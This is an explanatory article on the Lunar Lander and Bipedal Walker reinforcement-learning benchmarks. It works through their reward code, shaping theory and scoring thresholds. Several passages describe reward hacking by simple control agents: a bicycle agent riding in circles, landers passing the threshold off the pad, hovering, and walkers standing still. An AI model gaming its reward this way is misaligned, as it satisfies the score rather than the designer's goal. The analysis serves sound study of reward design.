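# Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker as reinforcement-learning benchmarks, and what they show about reward design

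## The two tasks and the basics of reinforcement learning

Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker are small simulated control tasks that researchers use to train and compare reinforcement-learning algorithms. In Lunar Lander, a program steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. In Bipedal Walker, it controls the motors of a two-legged robot to make it walk across uneven ground. Both tasks are part of Gymnasium, a free software library that began in 2016 as OpenAI Gym.

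Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without showing it correct behaviour. The program receives a number called a reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The designer therefore has to express much of what they want in the rule that determines the rewards. For these two tasks, the rule is short enough to read in full, which makes it fairly easy to see where it differs from what the designer intended.

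### The lander as a player sees it

In Lunar Lander, two flags mark a flat pad in the middle of jagged ground. The lander starts at the top centre of the screen, and a random push sends it drifting. The player controls a main engine underneath the lander and a small engine on each side for turning. The lander should come down on its two legs. If its body touches the ground or it drifts off the side of the screen, the attempt ends in failure. The attempt also ends when the lander comes to rest, on the pad or anywhere else.

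On every step, a learning algorithm normally receives eight numbers rather than an image. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page lists them as horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and one yes-or-no reading per leg for contact with the ground. The pad is always at coordinates (0, 0), so the first two numbers also give the lander's position relative to the pad. The eight numbers don't include the shape of the ground, although Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source file for the task, sets new random heights around the pad at the start of each attempt.

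The standard version of Lunar Lander has four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right engine. The Farama Foundation justifies the on-off engines by Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory under which the best rocket trajectory uses either full thrust or none. A continuous version replaces the four actions with two throttles, each from -1 to 1. The main engine is off when its throttle is below 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power above 0. A side engine fires only when the other throttle is below -0.5 or above 0.5. Fuel is unlimited, but firing an engine lowers the score slightly.

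The simulation takes 50 steps per simulated second and stops after 1,000 steps, so an attempt lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. Klimov's code adds a small random scatter to the thrust, so the same action does not always have exactly the same effect. Users can also switch on wind. The simulation does not model a spacecraft faithfully, and the Farama Foundation lists known bugs, including side thrusters whose position on the body shifts with the craft's orientation.

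### The vocabulary, applied to the lander

The agent is the program that chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on (craft, moon, physics). The state is the complete condition of the environment at one moment, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. For the lander the two are nearly the same, and many writers call the eight numbers the state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

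*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) formally describes such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probabilities of the next state, a reward function, a set of observations with a rule that produces them, and a distribution of starting states. The paper writes the reward as $R(s, a, s')$, so it can depend on the state before the action, the action, and the state after it. A designer can therefore reward a *change*, such as getting closer to the pad, and much of the lander's reward works this way.

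The return, also called the score here, is the sum of the rewards over an episode, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$, where $T$ is the last step. Benchmarks report this plain sum. Training usually aims to maximize a discounted sum instead, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, typically 0.99, that shrinks each later reward. For example, the lander earns +100 for coming to rest. This is a terminal reward, which means it arrives on the step that ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds only about 5 points to the discounted sum calculated from 300 steps earlier, while the score includes all 100.

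Rewards can be sparse or dense. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous*, a variant for research on several objectives, splits the lander's reward into four parts: the ±100 at the end of the episode, a shaping reward, and separate penalties for the fuel used by the main engine and the side engines. An agent trained on the ±100 alone would face a sparse reward, because it would receive nothing until the episode ended. An untrained policy would have to land by luck before it had any success to learn from, and a crash right beside the pad would get the same -100 as a crash at the far edge of the screen.

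Designers get around this with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, here for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright. This makes the reward dense, meaning that nearly every step gives the agent some information about whether its situation is improving. But the agent now trains on the designer's guess about what progress looks like as well as on the goal.

An agent can get a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, which is called reward hacking. A specification is an explicit statement of what the agent must achieve and avoid, so that someone can check the agent's behavior without relying on the reward. "Come to rest between the flags without the body touching the ground" would be a specification for the lander.

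How an episode ends also affects learning. Towers and colleagues call it termination when the task itself ends, as in a crash, and truncation when the 1,000-step time limit cuts the episode short. Many algorithms estimate a value for each state, meaning the discounted reward still to come. After a crash that value is zero, but a lander hovering at step 1,000 could have kept collecting rewards, so the algorithm should use its estimate for that state. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the finish line terminates the episode, an agent can cross it on a path that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its reward. If the finish line only truncates the episode, training favours driving as though the race continued, which is slower and safer. OpenAI Gym long blurred this distinction, and its documentation describes a single "done" signal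 for crashes, successes and expired time.

### The walker

Bipedal Walker shows a side view of a robot with a hull and two legs, each with a hip and a knee. The robot starts upright at the left end of a strip of terrain, and the player must get it to the right end. The episode ends if the hull touches the ground or the robot passes the right end. In the normal version the ground is slightly uneven. A "hardcore" version adds obstacles the robot must climb over and pits it can fall into.

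The agent receives 24 numbers. A table in OpenAI's *BipedalWalker v2* lists them in order: four for the hull (angle, angular velocity, horizontal and vertical velocity), five for each leg (hip angle and speed, knee angle and speed, ground contact), and ten simulated lidar measurements of the distance to the terrain. None of them are coordinates, according to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page. The agent therefore has no direct reading of how far along the course it is.

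The walker moves using four motors, one per joint, each taking a value between -1 and 1. The Farama Foundation describes this value as a motor speed, but OpenAI lists torque control as the default and speed control as an option that users can enable by editing the source file.

| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Bipedal Walker, hardcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 8 numbers | 24 numbers | 24 numbers |
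| Actions | 4 buttons, or 2 throttles | 4 motors | 4 motors |
| Time limit | 1,000 steps | 1,600 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Solved threshold | 200 | 300 | 300 |

Both tasks come with a hand-written controller, which a user can run for testing or to produce demonstrations, so both can be done without learning. They are benchmarks because the learning algorithm starts without the programmer's knowledge of rockets or legs.

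### From Gym to Gymnasium

Klimov, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote both environments on top of Box2D, an open-source engine for two-dimensional physics. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) says the library's first beta release contained small textbook problems, algorithmic puzzles, Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots, and mentions Box2D tasks among the additions since. The library's common interface was meant to let researchers move an algorithm from one task to another with little new code.

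They also promised to raise a task's version number whenever its behaviour changed, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. Version 1 of the lander added the leg-contact readings and the points for touching down, rescaled the reward and made the opening push stronger. The lander's current version, 3, fixed a source of non-deterministic behaviour. Version 3 of the walker made its lidar return the closest trace instead of the furthest.

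OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the release. According to the announcement by the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement-learning software, maintenance had stopped by late 2020, and OpenAI handed control of the code to the group behind the foundation in early 2021. By October 2022 users had installed Gym more than 43 million times. That month the foundation released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that it develops in place of the original, which no longer receives updates. The foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list version 1.3.0 on 22 April 2026.

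### What counts as solved

The solved threshold is 200 points for the lander and 300 for the walker. On OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page where users entered their own results, an agent had to average this score over 100 consecutive episodes. The same rule applied to both versions of the lander and both walker courses. Later usage is looser. The Farama Foundation now counts a single lander episode as a solution if it scores at least 200. The example walker settings in DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, use a stopping value of 300 and only five evaluation episodes.

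Brockman and colleagues say that they choose the threshold for each task "in an ad-hoc way", for instance as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They wanted thresholds mainly to measure learning speed, by counting the episodes an algorithm needs before its average score passes the threshold, since anyone with enough computing power can raise the final score. On the OpenAI leaderboard, those counts run from 16 to 499,474 for the standard lander. Only three entries for the hardcore walker give a count, and the lowest is 3,593. The walker tables also mix results from versions 2 and 3, although version numbers were supposed to prevent such comparisons.

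A score is meaningful only if it is measured with the default reward, the one that ships with the standard environment. Researchers may train with any reward they like, but they have to evaluate with the default. One user on the same leaderboard did not do this for Car Racing, Klimov's third Box2D task, which has a threshold of 900. The user trained with a softened penalty for failure, kept it for the evaluation, and got 901. Contributors who tested the agent themselves got 820.

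Changing the task has the same effect as changing the reward. In Gym, the time limit and the threshold are settings attached to a task's registered name. OpenAI's *FAQ* tells users who alter a task to register it under a new name, so that they do not compare an easy variant with the original. Results also depend on chance, because each lander episode has its own random terrain and opening push, and training involves further randomness. A seed is a number that fixes this randomness and makes a run repeatable. Careful experimenters train with several seeds, since one run may have been lucky.

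### The algorithms

Six algorithms come up repeatedly in experiments on these tasks.

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the highest, so it suits the four-button lander but cannot drive the walker's motors directly.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how far the policy moves in one update.
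- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and an estimate of action values from stored experience, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two value estimates and relies on the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too optimistic.
- TQC (truncated quantile critics) extends SAC by predicting a whole distribution of possible returns and discarding the most optimistic part.
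- Evolution strategies make random changes to the network's weights, run episodes with each variant, and shift the weights towards the variants that scored well.

### Why such small tasks persist

Part of the answer is that the tasks need little computing power. Towers and colleagues describe the Box2D tasks as a real but "very tractable" challenge, one step above the simplest control problems, which leave out collisions and contact forces. They timed the lander on a MacBook Pro and on Google Colab, a service for running code through a web browser. Neuromatch, which runs online courses, has a teaching notebook that loads the lander and DQN in Colab. A student can train an agent, change one number in the reward and train again without a computing cluster.

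Lunar Lander is also useful for studying reward design because its reward code is short, taking up about two dozen of the 817 lines in Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*. A reader can work out which behaviour each term rewards, then watch whether a trained agent does it.

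## How Lunar Lander computes its score

On every step, the lander's code calculates one number that rates the current state, and most of the reward is the change in that number since the step before. The usual name for such a number is a potential, written Φ. In *lunar_lander.py*, where the variable has the name "shaping", the formula is

$$\Phi = -100\,d - 100\,v - 100\,|\theta| + 10\,c$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the centre of the pad, $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the tilt in radians and $c$ is the number of legs touching the ground. The potential peaks at 20, when the craft stands still and upright on both legs at the centre of the pad, and is well below zero for most of a flight.

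### The terms of the potential

One unit of distance is half the screen's width horizontally and half its height vertically. A lander at the left or right edge therefore has 100 points less potential than one at the centre. The craft starts 1.41 units above the pad, so its potential is about -141 before speed is counted.

The code divides positions by half the screen size but multiplies velocities by it, which looks like a slip. As a result, the speed term subtracts 20 points for each simulator unit per second of sideways drift, but 13 for falling at the same physical speed.

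Tilt lowers the potential by 100 points per radian, or about 17 points for 10 degrees. The formula leaves out angular velocity, so spinning affects the potential only by changing the angle. The angle does not reset after a full turn. A lander that somersaulted once and then settled perfectly on the pad would have an angle of $2\pi$ and a potential 628 points lower than one that landed the same way without somersaulting.

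The leg term adds 10 points for each leg on the ground and removes them if the leg lifts off again, so bouncing does not raise the score. According to a comment in the code, the intention is to give a lander negative reward if it loses contact after landing.

### From potential to reward

On an ordinary step, the reward is the change in potential minus the cost of fuel:

$$r = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - 0.3\,m - 0.03\,k$$

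where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, and $m$ and $k$ are the power of the main engine and the side engines. In the four-button version each is 1 when the engine fires and 0 when it doesn't. In the continuous version a main engine at half power costs 0.15.

A lander directly above the pad, upright and sinking at a steady 2 simulator units per second, moves 0.04 units per step. This raises the distance term by 0.6 points. Its speed and tilt don't change, so they add nothing. The fuel needed to hold that speed against gravity subtracts about 0.17 points per step on average, so the lander gains a little over 0.4 points per step. If it climbed at the same speed instead, the distance term would fall by 0.6 points per step.

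On the last step, the code replaces the calculated reward with -100 if the hull touches the ground or the lander drifts off the side, or with +100 if the lander has come to rest. The code checks only the horizontal position to decide whether the lander has left the frame, so the lander can fly out through the top of the screen and come back, losing potential on the way up and regaining it on the way down.

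The code treats the lander as having come to rest when Box2D, the physics engine, puts it to sleep, which Box2D does once a body has stopped moving. The code doesn't check where the lander has come to rest. It calculates the horizontal positions of the two flags only to draw them on the screen.

Firing an engine wakes the body, so the agent has to learn to stop firing once it has landed. If it keeps firing its side engines after a safe touchdown, it loses 0.03 points per frame and never receives the 100 points.

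### A full score, worked through

Since each step pays a difference, the intermediate potentials cancel when one adds up an episode. If $T$ is the last step, what remains is

$$\text{score} = \Phi(s_{T-1}) - \Phi(s_0) - \text{fuel} \pm 100$$

The score depends on the starting potential, the potential just before the end, the fuel used and how the episode ends. The path between start and end affects the score only through fuel use.

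The figures below are calculated from the constants in the code. The starting potential is -141 minus a speed term from the opening push. This term averages about 50 points and can reach just under 100. With no push, a lander that ends at the centre of the pad goes from -141 to 20, a gain of 161. According to another comment in the code, the built-in hand-written controller uses about 30 points of fuel. With the +100 for coming to rest, the score is about 161 - 30 + 100 = 231.

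Any initial push adds to this score, because the lander starts with a lower potential and regains the difference when it slows down. An average push brings a perfect landing to about 280. A harder start leads to a higher score, provided the agent can handle it.

The original author's estimate is close. The header comment from Gym, preserved in plangym, a library with a faster version of the lander, gives "about 100..140 points" for moving from the top of the screen to the pad. Adding 20 for the legs and 100 for coming to rest, then subtracting 30 for fuel, gives 190 to 230. The solved threshold of 200 falls inside that range, so a decent landing on the pad seems to meet it with little margin.

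Because of the push, a lander can miss the pad and still pass the threshold. The pad stretches from x = -0.2 to x = 0.2. A lander that comes to rest on level ground at x = 0.5, well outside the flags, loses 50 points for distance and nothing else. It scores 181 without a push and about 231 with an average one, which is enough to pass.

| How the episode ends (calculated from the code) | Score without a push | Score with an average push |
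|---|---|---|
| At rest, centre of the pad | 231 | about 280 |
| At rest, edge of the pad (x = 0.2) | 211 | about 260 |
| At rest, level ground at x = 0.5 | 181 | about 230 |
| At rest, level ground at x = 0.8 | 151 | about 200 |
| Gentle approach to the pad, then a crash | 11 | about 60 |

The table assumes a loss of 30 points for fuel in every row. The ground outside the pad usually slopes, and a lander resting at 10 degrees would lose another 17 points. Still, a lander resting just inside the flags scores almost the same as one resting just outside them. A policy that always came to rest on level ground at x = 0.5 would have a high enough average score to count as solving the task, even though it would never have landed on the pad.

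The formula also scores some crashes higher than others. A lander that falls from the top without using its engines hits the ground at a speed that lowers its potential by about 180 points. With no initial push, it scores roughly -140, ignoring any impact the legs absorb. A lander that approaches gently and then tips over scores about 11.

When the lander crashes, the code replaces the last reward with -100 instead of adding -100 to the usual change in potential. This matters because an impact stops the craft. If the code added the penalty, the sudden stop would count as a large improvement in speed, and the lander could receive a positive reward on the step when it hit the ground.

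### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Rewarding an agent for progress can go badly wrong. In the best-known example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the part that led away.

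Klassen (2016) gives a smaller example in lecture slides on reward shaping. On a short track, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, so a move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1. The agent therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can repeat this forever and eventually score more than it could by finishing.

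The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every move back. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. More generally, the designer can give each position a potential and add the change in potential to the agent's reward on each move. Any loop ends at the potential it started from, so it earns nothing extra.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Take any task with reward $R$ and discount factor γ, choose any potential Φ, and add to each reward

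$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the added reward is potential-based, the same policies are optimal with or without it. A potential that measures progress poorly may still slow learning.

The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best discounted return an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks the future into the next reward plus everything after it:

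$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the added reward, and its solution is $Q^* - \Phi$. The shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions, and therefore the best action, doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

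Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it helps by changing where learning starts. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the best action would then always earn exactly zero and every worse action would earn less, so the agent would barely need to look ahead. The lander's formula is a rough, hand-made guess at that value.

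Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has no general guarantee and has to check.

### The condition at the end of an episode

There is a catch for tasks that end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaped rewards over an episode of $N$ steps and found that

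$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is harmless because the agent can't change it. But the agent's actions affect where the episode ends, and therefore $\Phi(s_N)$. If final states have different potentials, the agent gets more reward for ending in some than in others. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

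Grześ gives an example with two final states. Reaching the first gives no reward, but it has a potential of 1,000. Reaching the second gives a reward of 100, and it has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, however, it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the first for any γ above about 0.1.

Setting the final potential to zero makes the last shaping reward $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels whatever potential the agent had built up. Leaving out the last shaping reward doesn't work. Grześ, who had suggested doing so in earlier work, explains that the agent would keep the rewards it had already collected for reaching the state just before the end.

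Müller and Kudenko note that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short, because there is no later step at which to subtract it.

### Where the lander departs from the theorem

The lander's reward looks like potential-based shaping, but it breaks the conditions in two places.

Lunar Lander's shaping reward omits the discount factor γ. The code adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, while the theorem requires $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for an algorithm that trains with γ = 0.99. The difference is $(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$, or 1% of the new state's potential on every step. High above the pad, where the potential is -141, this is a penalty of 1.4 points per step, several times the fuel penalty. Close to the pad it almost vanishes. The lander's reward thus gives the agent more incentive than the theorem's version to get near the pad quickly and stay there.

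Omitting γ has some merit. Müller and Kudenko show that with a negative potential, the correct formula can reward small steps in the wrong direction. At a potential of -141 and γ = 0.99, a lander that did nothing useful for a step would earn +1.4, and it could still earn a positive reward while drifting slightly away from the pad. The theorem guarantees that these rewards balance out in the end, but a learner at the start of training responds only to the misleading immediate reward. Without γ, moving away always loses points. The benchmark score is undiscounted, so $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ is already the correct form for it.

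Lunar Lander also omits the last difference in potential, which affects the score as well as the training. Under the theorem, the final step would have to cancel the potential that the lander had reached. It would take 20 points from a lander at the centre of the pad and return 30 points to one standing at x = 0.5, whose potential is -30. Both would then score 211 without a push, as would a lander at rest on any other spot, given the same fuel. Instead, the code replaces the last reward with +100 and keeps the earlier shaping rewards, which is close to the fix that Grześ found inadequate.

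The lander prefers the pad only because its shaping violates the theorem's conditions. Without the shaping, the reward is +100 for coming to rest anywhere, -100 for failing, and a penalty for using fuel. The best policy would be to land wherever the craft could do so quickly and with little fuel. The theorem keeps the designer's guesses about progress from changing which policy is best under the base reward, but here the base reward doesn't depend on the pad, and the designer's goal is partly in the shaping. A user who changed the code to satisfy the theorem would remove the agent's reason to aim between the flags.

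In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) split the lander's controls between two partners, one on the main engine and one on the side engines, to study how agents might work with people. They kept the standard potential and trained at γ = 0.99, but changed the reward for landing because the standard reward "permits landing anywhere on the terrain", whereas human players naturally aim for the pad between the flags. An agent and a person would work together poorly if they were trying to land in different places.

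Their reward for coming to rest is 100 minus a penalty that depends on $d$, here the horizontal distance from the centre of the pad. The penalty is zero up to $d = 0.2$. Beyond that it is

$$P(d) = 25 + 93.75\,(d - 0.2)$$

A lander just outside the flags already loses 25 points, and one at the edge of the screen loses the whole 100. At x = 0.5 the penalty is about 53 points. With an average push, this would lower the score of the landing in the table from about 230 to below 180, under the solved threshold. Simmons and colleagues thus make the terminal reward depend on how close the lander is to the pad, while the default version rewards closeness only through the gentle slope of the potential. They deduct the penalty only from landings, so a crash loses 100 points wherever it happens.

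### Why an agent might prefer to hover

A lander can also hover without landing anywhere. While it stays in one place, its potential is constant, and the only reward it receives is negative, for using fuel.

Hovering loses about 0.17 points per frame through the penalty for firing the main engine. Gravity adds 0.2 simulator units per second to the lander's falling speed on each frame. The lander, including its legs, has a mass of about 5, calculated from its outline and density. At that mass, each firing of the main engine adds about 0.35 units per second of upward speed on average. The engine therefore has to fire on about 57% of frames to keep the lander hovering, and each firing loses 0.3 points.

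For an algorithm that trains with γ = 0.99, the cost of hovering forever is 0.17 / (1 - 0.99), or about 17 points. Now suppose the agent could try to land instead and would succeed with probability $p$. Counting only the terminal rewards, the attempt is worth $100p - 100(1-p)$. It beats hovering when

$$200p - 100 > -17$$

which means when $p$ is above roughly 41%. An agent that crashes more often than that gets a higher discounted return by staying in the air. The length of the attempt makes no difference as long as it burns fuel at the same rate as hovering, because discounting then shrinks both sides equally.

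The threshold is approximate because a successful landing also earns points for the remaining descent and for the two legs touching the ground. If these come to 40 points, and a crash earns none of them, the agent needs a success rate of only about 35%. But early in training an agent may well land less often than that, and the reward then encourages it to put off the attempts from which it would learn to land.

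Hovering for 800 steps lowers the benchmark score by about 137 points, more than the 100 points lost in a crash. The two penalties are equal at about 580 steps, or just under 12 simulated seconds. A lander that reached the pad after 200 steps would therefore score higher by crashing immediately than by hovering until the time limit. In training with γ = 0.99, however, the penalty for crashing is almost six times the penalty for hovering forever.

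Both rankings come from the same reward function, but they differ because of the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for endless hovering rises to about 170 points, which makes even a guaranteed crash preferable. Hovering and crashing score equally at about γ = 0.998. Although γ looks like a technical setting of the algorithm, changing it also changes how willing the agent is to risk a landing.

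Simmons and colleagues describe the fuel penalties as a way to discourage "inefficient hovering or erratic manoeuvres". At γ = 0.99, the penalties make hovering unattractive to an agent that can already land fairly reliably, but they have much less effect on one that can't.

### The version history as a list of repairs

Some of these terms look like repairs to earlier rewards, and the lander's version history supports that reading, though its entries are terse.

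Version 1 added points for touching down and an equal deduction for losing contact. A touchdown bonus alone would repeat the mistake with the bicycle, because a lander could hop on the pad and collect 10 points per leg each time, using little fuel. Klimov put leg contact into the potential, so the contact points lost and regained in a hop cancel exactly.

The same version rescaled the reward (the entry reads "reward renormalized to 200") and strengthened the initial push, which helps explain why off-pad landings can pass. The threshold matches the score for a landing from a nearly stationary start, and the push adds points to that score. A comment beside the setting suggests raising the push by half to make the game harder, which would raise the average score of a perfect landing by about another 25 points while the threshold stayed at 200.

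The entry for version 2 is "Count energy spent". The history does not give the earlier fuel penalties or the reason for the change. If firing the engines had carried no penalty before, neither had hovering. An agent would have needed a success rate above 50% before trying to land was worthwhile in training, and a hovering lander would always have outscored a crashed one, however long it stayed up. The energy penalty would then have lowered the required success rate to about 41% and made hovering reduce the score.

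The entries for version 3 list no change to the reward, and the latest relevant change is in the documentation. An earlier edition of the Farama Foundation's page listed an "additional reward" of +100 for "landing safely". Both phrases are misleading. The newest edition explains that the final reward is "replaced (not added to)" and that a lander that comes to rest qualifies "whether or not it is on the landing pad".

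## How Bipedal Walker computes its score

Bipedal Walker's reward is built like the lander's, from the change in a potential, a charge for using the motors and a fixed penalty for failure. The potential has only two terms:

$$\Phi = \frac{130}{30}\,x - 5\,|\theta|$$

Here $x$ is the hull's horizontal position in simulator units and $\theta$ is its tilt in radians. The formula and the constants below come from Docs.rs' *gmgn 0.4.3*, a Rust library that mirrors the Gymnasium environment.

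Papers sometimes print a slightly different formula. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that generates obstacle courses for the walker while training agents to cross them. The paper's reward formula has the same constants, 130 and 5, but omits the division by 30. With positions in simulator units, the standard course would be worth almost 11,000 points under this formula.

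### The terms of the reward

On an ordinary step, the reward is

$$r = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - 0.028\,\big(|a_1| + |a_2| + |a_3| + |a_4|\big)$$

where each $a_i$ is the agent's setting for one motor, between -1 and 1. The 0.028 is the maximum torque of 80 multiplied by a price of 0.00035. Running all four motors at full torque therefore costs 0.112 points per step.

The walker earns 4.33 points for each unit it moves forward and loses the same amount for each unit it moves back, so rocking back and forth earns nothing. The hull is about 2.1 units long, so moving forward one body length earns about 9 points.

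The walker's tilt penalty is 5 points per radian, compared with 100 for the lander. Because the penalty is part of the potential, a walker that leaned forward by 30 degrees for the entire course would lose only 2.6 points in total, which it could regain by walking 0.6 units. Wang and colleagues say the reward encourages agents to keep their hulls straight, but it does so only very weakly.

The sign of an action sets the motor's target direction, and its size sets the maximum torque the motor may apply. The motor penalty is based on that maximum even if the motor applies less, so it only approximates the energy used.

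The standard code replaces a step's reward with -100 and ends the episode if the hull touches the ground or moves left of $x = 0$, where the ground begins. The walker starts at $x = 4.67$, so it has some room to back up, and a step backward loses only the reward for the progress it undoes. *TRACED* (2025), which trains agents on a variant of the hardcore course, says instead that an episode ends with the -100 penalty whenever the agent "falls or moves backward".

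The episode also ends when the hull passes $x = 88.67$, near the right end, but there is no bonus for getting there. A comment in the Docs.rs code lists "+300 for reaching the far end", but the code beneath it rewards only progress along the way. A walker can even dive over the line, because the episode ends as a normal finish if the hull crosses before touching the ground. A tilt of 45 degrees lowers the score by about 4 points.

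### What the course is worth

From start to finish the hull travels 84 units, and

$$84 \times \frac{130}{30} = 364$$

A walker that completes the course therefore scores 364 points, minus its motor penalties and about a point for any final tilt. *Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient Method for Bipedal Locomotion on Rough Terrain Challenge* (2017) gives almost the same figure, 360. *TRACED* gives the maximum as 300, which is the threshold for considering the task solved.

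A walker that reaches the end can lose up to 64 points to motor torque and still meet the 300-point threshold. If it takes all 1,600 steps, it can average 36% of full torque. If it finishes in 1,000 steps, it can average 57%, and if it finishes within about 570, it can run every motor at full torque throughout. At full torque for all 1,600 steps, it would lose 179 points and score 185.

A walker can also pass without reaching the end. One that covers 90% of the course before time runs out earns about 328 points, so it passes if the torque penalty is less than 28 points. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting a course as solved only if the agent reaches the far end and scores at least 230. They chose 230 to ensure that the walker is reasonably efficient.

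The best published agents lose about that little to torque. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the top entry for the normal course is a TQC agent with an average score of 334.73 and a standard deviation of 0.28. It loses about 29 points to torque and tilt. If it took 1,000 time steps, its torque averaged roughly a quarter of the maximum. The next two entries, also trained with TQC, average 332.83 and 329.11, and the best SAC entry averages 321.84.

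A single fall would have made these agents' scores vary far more, so they must all reach the end reliably. The 13 points between the best TQC and SAC agents therefore come almost entirely from differences in motor use. A score below 300 could mean that a walker falls, stops early or wastes torque, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

An agent can also fall occasionally and still count as solving the task. If it scores 335 on a clean run and 67 when it falls halfway, it can fall in about one episode in eight and still average 300.

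### Standing still, falling early and falling late

The walker loses 100 points if it falls, as much as it gains by covering 23 units, or 27% of the course. The table shows how this penalty affects the ranking of some simple policies.

| Policy (calculated from the code) | Score before motor charges |
|---|---|
| Stands still until time runs out | 0 |
| Walks a quarter of the course, then falls | -9 |
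| Walks half the course, then falls | 82 |
| Walks half the course, then stands still | 182 |
| Walks nearly to the end, then falls | about 264 |
| Completes the course | 364 |

The walker has to use its motors to stand still, because its joints go limp when all motor settings are zero. A test in the Docs.rs code checks that an episode with those settings ends by itself within 2,000 steps. Holding every motor at 10% torque for 1,600 steps loses about 18 points, which is still much better than falling near the start.

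This can trap a learner in a policy that stays upright but doesn't walk. A beginner that tries to walk usually falls within a few steps and scores near -100. If it then finds a way to stay upright, its score rises to about 0, and most small changes to that policy make it fall and score lower. To do better by walking, it has to stay up for a fairly long time.

A rough calculation shows how long. Suppose the walker moves fast enough to cross the course in 1,000 steps, so that it earns about 0.33 points per step after paying for torque. Suppose also that it has the same probability $h$ of falling on every step. The expected reward for the next step is

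$$0.33\,(1-h) - 100\,h$$

This is positive only if $h$ is below about 1 in 300. Walking therefore beats standing only if the walker stays up for more than 300 steps on average, or 6 simulated seconds. The discount factor doesn't change this threshold, because the walker faces the same risk and reward at every step while it is upright.

Discounting matters when the risk is concentrated in one place, such as the edge of a pit. With γ = 0.99, all the progress beyond the pit is worth at most about 33 points to the agent, so trying to cross is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 75% of the time. Without discounting, and with half the course still ahead, a success rate of about 37% would be enough.

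Dibachi and Azoulay (2021), in *Teaching a Robot to Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the trap with two different algorithms. The first was DQN, which needs a fixed list of actions, so they limited each motor to full torque forward, full torque backward or none, which gave 81 combinations. After 10,000 episodes, most scores were closer to zero than those of a random policy, but many training runs had produced a walker that took one step forward and then stood still. They attribute this to the walker having learned that moving carried a high risk of falling.

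Their second algorithm was augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. With a learning rate of 0.001, the walker again learned to take one step and then stand still. Its average score was just above zero, which fits the code, since a single step forward is worth a few points. With a learning rate of 0.02 it took several steps in a row, and with 0.06 its score passed 300 in fewer than 400 rounds of updates. The reward was the same in every run, so the task can be learned despite the trap, which mainly affects algorithms that explore too little.

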